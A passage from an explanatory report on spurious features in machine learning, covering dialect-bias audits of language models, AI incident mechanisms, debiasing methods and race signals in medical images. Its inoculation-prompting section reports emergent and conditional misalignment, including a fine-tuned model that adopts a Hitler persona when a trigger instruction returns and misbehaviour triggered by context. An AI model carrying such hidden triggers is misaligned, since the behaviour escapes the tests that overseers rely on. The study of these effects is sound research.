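The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives. For the paired tweets, the association of an adjective x with the dialect is:

association(x) = average over pairs of log [P(x | dialect text) / P(x | standard text)]

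If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version and 0.01 after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the word more with African American English.

Researchers tested 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models associated most strongly with African American English resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that white Americans reported to psychologists in the 1930s, such as "ignorant" and "lazy", but without the positive ones, such as "musical". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' associations were much more favourable, and in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they were entirely positive.

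In another test, the models had to choose a verdict or a sentence for an imaginary defendant, with one text by that person as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. They also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

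These rates do not estimate what would happen in a court. A tweet is no evidence of a crime, so every conviction was groundless. The 62.1% conviction rate for people who wrote standard English is therefore error, produced by forcing the models to choose without evidence. The difference between the two rates shows that the models used dialect in their decisions.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or nonstandard spelling could not explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "going to", were enough to produce the associations, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

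The evidence that the pattern came from the training data is weaker. Hofmann and colleagues point to stereotypes in web text, including parodies of the dialect, and argue that developers filter out open racism but overlook this subtler kind. Their explanation is plausible, especially since Caliskan and colleagues found that embeddings computed from web text associate African American names with unpleasant words. But nobody changed the training data to test whether the bias disappeared.

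Further training on human feedback, the fix developers relied on at the time, did not remove the negative associations with the dialect. GPT-3.5 had this training, unlike its predecessor GPT-3. From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, open associations with African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, while associations with the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may have differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Larger models also had stronger negative associations with the dialect than smaller ones, even though they were better at processing it.

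### Dialect bias in newer models

Dialect still affects the answers of more recent models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in the two dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American English.

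| Question | Change in "yes" answers | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

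The largest changes are also the hardest to interpret. When a model rates a text as unprofessional, the rating may accurately reflect a prejudice that US employers tend to have against the dialect. Whether the rating is wrong depends on what the person asking wants to know. A rating of the speaker as less intelligent is harder to defend, because the texts had the same content. Törnberg also added dialect features systematically, so they may have appeared more densely in his texts than in ordinary writing. Given what Hofmann and colleagues found about density, this could have made the effects larger.

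Törnberg got a different result in a second experiment, in which he inserted first names into short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 points for Black names and 7.6 for Arab names. Studies of human employers have found the opposite. He suggests that developers overcorrected when they trained their models against the best-known form of hiring bias. The experiment cannot confirm this, but if he is right, an auditor who tested only names might conclude that a model was fair or even favoured minorities, and miss a large penalty for dialect.

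The way people use a model also affects the size of the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the tweets used by Hofmann and colleagues for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Each pair of tweets had a dialect version and a standard English version. The effect size was the average difference in rating within a pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models rated each tweet separately, they rated the standard English versions as more articulate, with effect sizes from about 0.59 to 0.69. Effects across the traits were generally larger when a model was given both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 they increased by about 52% on average.

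Kondapally and colleagues point out that employers who rank applicants ask for comparisons of this kind. But real applicants do not send the same message in two dialects. In the test, a model can base a difference only on dialect, so the results may exaggerate how much dialect would matter in ordinary applications.

Naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias further in these comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that models are more favourable when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked models for opinions about a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a text with its dialect and asked models to rate it. A model could have learned to avoid insulting a group without learning to rate its members' writing fairly.

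All three audits support the claim that trained models use a pattern, but the tasks were invented, so the audits do not show how many people have lost a job or a place because of the pattern. Researchers use incident reports to study actual harm on a wider scale.

### Reports of incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of more than 1,200 reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses it to ask how the harm came about. From a close study of more than 200 cases, she derived six mechanisms:

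- **Harm by design:** the developers built the system to do something harmful.
- **Misuse:** people used the system to do harm against its developers' intentions.
- **Attacks:** someone hacked or manipulated the system.
- **AI failures:** the system made an error, malfunctioned, got worse over time or produced biased output.
- **Failures of human oversight:** people who were supposed to check the system did not catch or overrule its mistakes.
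- **Integration harm:** the system functioned as intended, but harm followed as a side effect of using it in that setting.

Her initial cases were not a random sample, so she tested the list on 200 incidents drawn at random. AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. Another 48 had too little information about the system to tell harm by design from misuse. Most incidents involved unintentional harm, and some involved more than one mechanism.

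Hoffmann puts biased output under AI failures, together with coding errors, although integration harm sounds more like the subject of this report, a model that works as trained and still does damage. The figure of 89 therefore combines cases that fit this description with cases that don't. One of her examples is an Arkansas program that decided how many hours of home care disabled people received. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the scheme. This was an ordinary malfunction that correcting the software would fix.

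Another example is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. A program can produce such a gap without malfunctioning, even when its ratings predict arrest equally well in both groups. Suppose that, in each group, 60% of the people rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk are later arrested again. If the program rates 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants as high-risk, then 43% of the Black defendants who are not arrested again will have been rated high-risk, compared with 18% of the white defendants. Arrest may also be a poor measure of crime, just as cost was a poor measure of illness.

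The category matters because Hoffmann recommends a different remedy for each mechanism. For AI failures, she suggests performance standards, testing and procedures for challenging decisions. For integration harm, she suggests that organisations assess a system's likely effects before adopting it and consult the people it will affect. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would count as an AI failure because its output was biased. Yet an ordinary performance test would have shown that it predicted costs well. An assessment of whether cost was a fair measure of need would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

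The definition of integration harm leaves open whose intention counts. The health-care program predicted costs, as its designers intended, but did not do what hospitals wanted, which was to find the patients in greatest need. A third category, for systems that work as trained but not as their users want, would separate such cases from coding errors. It would be hard to apply because outsiders can rarely tell from a news report how a company trained its system.

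Some integration harms have little to do with learned patterns. Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound, and it led to about 70 dispatches a day. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. The delays would have happened even if the system had identified every gunshot correctly. Starbucks used scheduling software to match staff to expected customers, and its workers received irregular hours at short notice. That case resembles the health-care program because the software's target left out something people cared about.

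In other incidents, poor oversight contributed at least as much to the harm as the model did. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take an English exam required for UK visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have raised doubts about its accuracy, but human reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Without the training data, we cannot say whether the software had learned a misleading pattern or simply did not work. The same uncertainty applies to the database's 11 or more incidents of wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match, which also depended on police officers acting on the match.

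Incident records are therefore strongest as evidence that people were harmed, and weakest as evidence for the three earlier claims about data, training and the model. They also cannot show how common each mechanism is, because the database depends on journalists, who tend to report striking events. Such reporting can easily miss biases like the one in the health-care program, which no single patient could have discovered because it became visible only when researchers compared thousands of scores. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which sorts 499 incidents by how the harm arose, also relies on public reports.

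### The tank detector that probably never existed

The best-known story about a model learning the wrong thing has even less support. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network worked perfectly in testing but failed in use, because the photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992 and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions disagree about whether the network was meant to tell American tanks from Russian ones or to find tanks hidden among trees. They also disagree about what it learned to recognise instead, which could be clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. None can be traced to an original report. The likely source is a question that the computer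 scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about early work on recognising tanks. He was speculating about what might have gone wrong, and the researchers had in fact assembled their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

A similar story, about a network that learned to separate wolves from dogs by looking for snow, is based on a real network that researchers deliberately trained badly. They wanted to see whether people would notice the flaw when shown an explanation of the network's answers. People who retell the story as an accident wrongly imply that the snow cue arose naturally in the data.

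Both stories spread easily because each contains a failure and a neat explanation for it. Real incidents seldom come with a tested explanation. A report's claim that biased data caused a system to fail may be a guess like Fredkin's. It needs a check like the one by Zech and colleagues, who changed how many pneumonia cases came from each hospital and saw the networks' results change.

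## Trials of methods that make a model ignore a feature

If a feature causes a model's errors, removing its influence should make those errors rarer, as happened when researchers removed the feature maps in CLIP that respond to text. Most methods for removing a feature's influence need someone to supply information that ordinary training does not use, such as which examples break the correlation or what the unwanted feature is. The trials measure errors on test data, not harm to people, so they mainly test whether the trained model uses the pattern.

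### Labels for the exceptions

Suppose someone has labelled every training example with its group, such as "waterbird on land". Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses these labels to change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the loss of the group that is currently doing worst:

minimise, over possible models, max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

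For example, a rule based on the background might have a loss of 0.1 on 95% of photographs and 2.0 on the rest, and a rule based on the bird might have a loss of 0.3 on all of them. Ordinary training favours the background rule because its average loss is lower, at 0.195, while group DRO favours the bird rule because its worst-group loss is lower, at 0.3.

Sagawa and colleagues found that the new objective was not enough on its own. When they trained networks in the usual way, until the networks fitted every example, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on the celebrity photographs. A network that has memorised the exceptions has almost no loss in any group, so there is little left for the objective to reduce. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on the celebrity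 photographs, compared with 6.7% and 25.0% for ordinary training stopped equally early. Its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training, by 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 2.8 points on the photographs.

Another method takes less computation because it retrains only the last layer of the network, which turns the representation into an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

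| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Celebrity photographs | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| Online comments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Both methods lower average accuracy, as the theory predicts, because the unwanted feature really does help on data that contain the correlation.

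The new last layer can use only what is already in the representation, so its success implies that the original network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. A second test by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary network from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94%.

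These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds there. To rule this out, the team trained small networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, which join a digit and a more complex picture that both indicate the label. When the digit was always right, the networks relied on it entirely, but a new last layer could still identify the second picture if it showed clothing or another digit. For cars and trucks, this worked well only if the digit was wrong in at least 1% of the training images. A very simple cue that is never wrong can therefore prevent a network from learning a complex feature properly.

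Some of a model's reliance on unwanted features also comes from layers before the last. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on Geirhos and colleagues' photographs, redrawn in the style of paintings, raised the share of its decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained on those images from scratch reached 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

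The exceptions used for retraining should be images the network was not trained on. In *ProME* (2026), a last layer fitted to held-out images beat one fitted to training images by 18.68 points on Waterbirds, but by only 1.83 points on the celebrity photographs. Waterbirds has far fewer exceptions in its training data, and once a network has memorised them, they probably no longer reveal its reliance on the background.

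A few labelled examples can be enough to train a model to ignore a feature, if the labels are accurate. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that weights the training data using a small reference set. On Waterbirds, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% with about 60 reference examples and 90.9% with the full reference set. The latter figure fell to 82.5% when 30% of the reference examples had the wrong class label.

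### Data from several environments

Developers who cannot say which feature is unwanted may still know where each example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes using this information to find features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. If Φ is the part of a network that computes the representation and β is the classifier on top of it, the objective is:

minimise the average over environments e of lossₑ(Φ, β), where β must be the best classifier for Φ in every environment

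Suppose a digit's colour indicates the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while its shape does so 75% of the time in both. If the model represents only colour, the best estimate of the label's probability differs between the environments, so no single classifier is best in both. A single classifier can be best in both if the model represents only shape. Finding such a representation exactly is hard, so the practical version of the method adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the classifier departs from the best one for each environment.

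In the paper's own test on coloured digits, the network trained with the new method was less accurate on the training data than an ordinary one, but it relied less on colour and did better when the colours were reversed.

Later work showed that the condition can easily fail to exclude unwanted features. For example, suppose a photograph's background and lighting are independent cues to whether it shows a cow. The background is right 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the lighting is right 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If a representation records only how many of the two cues indicate a cow, the chance of a cow is 97% in both environments when both cues do, and 50% in both when only one does. The same classifier is therefore best in each environment, so the representation meets the condition even though it records nothing about the animal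 itself. It is also right 85% of the time, so it would outperform a feature of the animal that is right 75% of the time.

Environmental features are those whose relation to the label varies between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, for linear models with unlimited data, invariant risk minimization finds the intended predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, the solution relies on those features. Photographs may have hundreds of them, while a developer may have data from only a few places.

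Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear networks, some predictors almost satisfy the objective and behave as intended on the training data, but behave like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. The proof does not show that training will find such a predictor.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the practical version of invariant risk minimisation can also miss the right features, even in simple problems like those that motivated it. It can do worse than ordinary training on new environments, and it is very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a test on another set of coloured digits, with two ways of dividing the data into environments. Invariant risk minimisation never beat ordinary training,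 while converting the pictures to greyscale, which requires knowing that colour is the problem, worked perfectly.

The method often left the unwanted feature in place, so these failures are not evidence against the account. They show that a more elaborate objective does not always improve results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which carefully tuned ordinary training outperformed many methods designed for new environments on image benchmarks.

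### Edits to a known feature

If people can name the unwanted feature, they can cancel its effect without retraining the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create a version of each input for every value of the feature, such as a biography of a man and the same biography of a woman. They then average the model's answers:

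estimate(x) = Σₛ wₛ × (model's estimate for the version of x with value s)

The choice of weights wₛ matters. Suppose a model has to tell attorneys from paralegals. The two are equally common in its training data, but 95% of the attorneys and only 5% of the paralegals are men. Suppose one person's job description, taken alone, makes it 80% likely that they are an attorney. The model gives a 99% probability of attorney for the male version and 17% for the female one. With equal weights, the average is 58%. The correct weights are the shares of men and women among training biographies with such a description. These are 77% and 23%, and they give an average of 80%.

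Matton and colleagues prove that weights of this kind produce the most accurate predictor that ignores the feature. But the weights depend on the training data, so in general nobody can recover them from the trained model and unlabelled test data. Equal weights still put the cases in the right order but give the wrong probabilities. Under further assumptions, one can recover the correct weights from the probability that a language model gives to the text of each version. The team's procedure therefore includes three checks. The first measures how strongly the feature affects the model's answers, and the other two test for signs that the assumptions fail. The procedure uses equal weights if the effect is weak, because the choice of weights then matters little, or if either sign appears.

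The researchers tested the procedure on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion weights. In one task, a model judged whether a mathematical solution was correct after reading the user's opinion of it. In the other, it classified biographies. They fine-tuned the models on data that strongly linked an irrelevant feature to the answer, then reversed the link in the test. For models fine-tuned to predict the whole text, the procedure raised the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, from 0.06 to 0.73 on the mathematics and from 0.27 to 0.93 on the biographies. Models trained on balanced data scored 0.69 and 0.94. For models fine-tuned only on the answers, the procedure gave an AUC of 0.68 on the mathematics, well below the 0.79 from balanced training.

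The edits change little besides the feature, so the gains are strong evidence that the models had been using it. The gains also appeared without fine-tuning. When the users' opinions were misleading, equal weighting raised the models' AUC from 0.11 to 0.61 on the mathematics, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 on the biographies.

The method needs an extra answer for each value of the feature. For the biographies, it also needed another language model, Claude Opus, to rewrite the text. Above all, someone must know which feature the model should ignore and list its possible values.

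### Changes inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's representations can block an unwanted concept during training. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, they first find directions in the representation that correspond to the concept. For a single direction v of length 1, they replace each representation h with:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The method does this both when computing the model's output and when computing how to adjust the weights. The model therefore cannot lower its loss by using the concept along that direction, though it might still use the concept along a direction the researchers missed.

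In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared concept ablation with several other methods in nine experiments, each with one trait they wanted a language model to learn and one they did not. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than changing the training prompt. It did slightly better than prompting when the model could not produce the unwanted trait on request. The results varied widely between experiments, and the team was testing a rival method of its own.

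Trajectory-guided steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts individual answers. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, which had to decide from hospital discharge summaries whether patients had each of 16 diseases. Changing one word for the patient's gender changed 25.1% of its answers, and 53.5% of those about high blood pressure. The researchers estimated which answer the model favoured at each layer, then compared an intermediate layer with the last one:

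- If both favoured the same answer and the preference had grown clearly stronger, they pushed the output further towards that answer.
- If both favoured "yes" but the preference had hardly grown, they pushed the output towards "no".
- In all other cases, they left the answer alone.

This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, so most of the dependence on gender remained. The share fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for high blood pressure but rose by more than three percentage points for two other diseases.

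Steering fixed errors caused by gender more often than other errors. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender changed, but only 4.9% of the others. To check whether the gender-related errors were just easier to fix, Sakib and colleagues pushed every wrong answer towards the right one by the same amount. This fixed 13.7% of the gender-related errors and 14.8% of the others, so ease does not explain why steering fixed a larger share of the gender-related errors.

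The method needs no information about the unwanted feature, but choosing two settings requires labelled examples. It works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, and the researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion weights and on biomedical text.

### Requests for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes only the instructions in the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. To teach it only the capitals, the team added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the instruction out after training. The resulting model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model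 answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

The likely reason is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If it raises the probability of a Spanish word from 5% to 95%, the training loss on that word falls from 4.3 bits to 0.07, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented facts worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

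The same method reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow bad data. When the training prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code misbehaved far less on other subjects, although they still wrote insecure code. A longer prompt stating that the model's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not. Riché and colleagues cite a 75–90% reduction when Anthropic's researchers used inoculation in reinforcement learning for their own models.

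The method can weaken the trait people want. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, but did not have this effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. A more serious problem is that the model may keep the unwanted trait and show it only in some contexts.

*Conditional misalignment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 answers, all in an unusual format, matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model almost never did so without a system prompt. But restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. Results varied between training runs, and with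 a differently worded training instruction, only prompts very similar to it did this.

Diluting bad data with good data can produce the same problem. In another of the paper's experiments, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A test that does not resemble the training data can therefore miss misalignment that remains after a remedy.

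Training a model on answers it had written itself reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. When the inoculation prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to about 12% of questions after training on its own answers, compared with about 22% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped only partly.

Inoculation adapters, small sets of added weights like those in LoRA, are meant to avoid leaving such a trigger. Riché and colleagues first train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They freeze it and attach it to the model while they train a second adapter on data that contain both the unwanted trait and a wanted one. The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second adapter less toward producing it. They then discard the first adapter and use only the second.

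Inoculation adapters also work for abilities that no prompt can elicit. In one experiment, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher the model did not know. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not use the cipher on request. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word during training.

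In three experiments where inoculation prompting had left hidden triggers, the basic adapter left none that the researchers could find, but it weakened the wanted trait more than prompting did. Two variants that adjust the strength of the frozen adapter kept more of the wanted trait, but one left a few weak triggers and the other left several clear ones. The average advantage over other methods is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. To use the method, developers must know the unwanted trait well enough to collect examples of it.

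### Methods for unknown features

Many methods are presented as working without group labels, but often this is true only of training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to choose the final model, including those that do not use it in training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* includes a variant that uses no group labels even for this choice. It can do well when the reference set resembles the test data. Collecting such a set is difficult without knowing what the unwanted correlation is, because the correlation must be no stronger in the set than it will be in use.

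The memorisation-guided method of Fazla and Hashemi goes further and uses no group labels at any stage. It exploits the tendency of networks to learn easy features first:

1. Train a network while repeatedly giving more weight to the examples it already finds easiest, so that it comes to rely on the easy feature.
2. Train a second network to predict what the first one leaves unexplained.
3. Select the examples that the first network found hard, since these probably break the correlation.
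4. Fill the remaining places with other examples, using the second network's losses to choose a suitable range of difficulty.
5. Train an ordinary network on the selected examples alone.

Using a selected 10% of the Waterbirds training images, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.91%, compared with 81.15% for ordinary training on all the images. A random 10% gave 62.15%, so the gain came from the selection. A balanced 10% chosen with group labels did only slightly better, at 92.67%. The method lowered average accuracy from 97.97% to 92.83%. It also raised worst-group accuracy on three other image datasets, by between 6 and 27 points.

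A large reported gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. Ordinary training scored 60.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds for Sagawa and colleagues, 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues, and 81.15% for Fazla and Hashemi, who gave the two classes equal weight. The three teams' best results are much closer together than their baselines.

The method also assumes that a network learns the unwanted feature first, instead of requiring people to know what that feature is. This assumption holds for backgrounds in Waterbirds and colours in the digit datasets, which researchers designed to have an easy spurious feature. If the easy feature were the one people wanted, the examples that were hard for the first network would include unusual cases and wrong labels, and the procedure would fill the new training set with them.

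## Deciding which learned features are acceptable

Most remedies depend on someone deciding which features a model should ignore. In the experiments, the researchers made that decision when they designed the data. In ordinary use, someone else has to decide, and they can't determine the answer from the data or the training loss.

### Why the data cannot settle it

Suppose a collection of photographs varies in only two ways, the size of the animal and the brightness of the light. Call these s and b, measure each so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, and suppose they are independent and follow the bell curve. If each photograph is a dot on a chart of size against brightness, the dots form a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

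u = (s + b)/√2, v = (s − b)/√2

The cloud looks the same as before because u and v, like size s and brightness b, are independent and each follow a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. A model that describes each photograph by u and v therefore fits the collection exactly as well as one that uses s and b, so the photographs can't be used to choose between them. But s and b are more useful to people who want a model to respond to size and ignore brightness, because a change in the light alone changes both u and v.

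In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond round clouds. For any two or more independent, continuous factors, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce exactly the same data, with every new factor depending on every old one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even unlimited unlabelled data would not help.

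The task may still be possible in practice despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit with the right assumptions, but someone has to supply those assumptions. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods designed to separate the underlying factors. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

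Labels rule out some models but often leave many that fit the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a model with a good test score might fail in use. The first is that relying on the wrong feature makes the model more accurate on the data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so the most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink, and anyone who repeats the training should get the same defect. The second is underspecification, which means that several models fit the data equally well and something arbitrary, such as the random starting weights, determines which one training produces.

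To detect the second kind, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such arbitrary choices and scored similarly on ordinary tests. They then ran three types of stress test on the models. A stratified test compares a model's performance on different groups, a shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, and a contrastive test changes one thing in an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Models with similar ordinary test scores performed differently on the stress tests in every application they tested, including medical imaging, language and predictions from health records.

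A model with the desired behaviour need not be less accurate on ordinary tests. But someone must decide what to vary and how the model should respond before a stress test can be used to choose between models.

### What people mean by "spurious"

Researchers often justify such decisions by calling a feature spurious, which sounds like a finding about the data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers and studied 65 of them closely. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but the machine-learning researchers they surveyed rarely discussed causes. They called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, did not hold on new data, was not one a person would use, or did harm.

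These meanings give conflicting verdicts on a single feature, the history of asthma in the pneumonia records.

| Objection | Does it apply to the asthma rule? |
|---|---|
| Not causal | Probably not. If the doctors were right, asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths. |
| Irrelevant | No. Doctors consider asthma important in pneumonia. |
| Does not generalise | Not at hospitals that treat asthmatics the same way, but it does once a hospital uses the rule to send them home. |
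| Unlike human reasoning | Yes. Doctors treat asthma as a danger, and the rule treats it as a good sign. |
| Harmful | Yes for deciding whom to admit, but not for an insurer's forecast of costs. |

The first row shows why causal knowledge may not settle such cases. The usual test of a cause is whether changing it would change the outcome, and asthma passes that test under the hospitals' existing practice.

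Other features fail the causal test but are still useful. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night vary together because both depend on the moon. Changing one would not affect the other, but Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well.

The remaining objections each require a further choice. A photograph labelled "tench" in ImageNet shows an angler holding the fish, and the angler is irrelevant only because the task allows a single label. Every correlation would be spurious if it had to hold in every conceivable dataset. Similarity to human reasoning matters when doctors have to trust a system, but it is a poor standard for a program that screens job applicants, since human recruiters can be prejudiced. Requiring this similarity would also rule out every predictive pattern that people cannot see, even the reliable ones. Bell and Wang conclude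 that people usually call a correlation spurious because of what a developer or user wants, and only rarely because of a property of the data.

### Race in medical images

Few people would want an X-ray model to use a patient's race, and radiologists long assumed that none could. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which experts are generally thought unable to do. On X-rays, the networks had AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing, and the results held at hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

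The team could not find out how the networks did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They also worked on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible.

Networks can learn information about race without being trained to predict it. In *Reading Race*, an earlier draft of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new last layer to predict race from its representation, which it did with an AUC of 0.86.

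Results vary with the type of scan. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the signal for race to fat under the skin and to image artefacts outside the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race much less well from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions apparently relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

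Evidence that diagnostic networks encode race does not show that they use it to diagnose disease. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that these networks encode race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. If training on diagnosis had taught them to rely on race, they would probably encode it more strongly.

### Whether removing race makes models fairer

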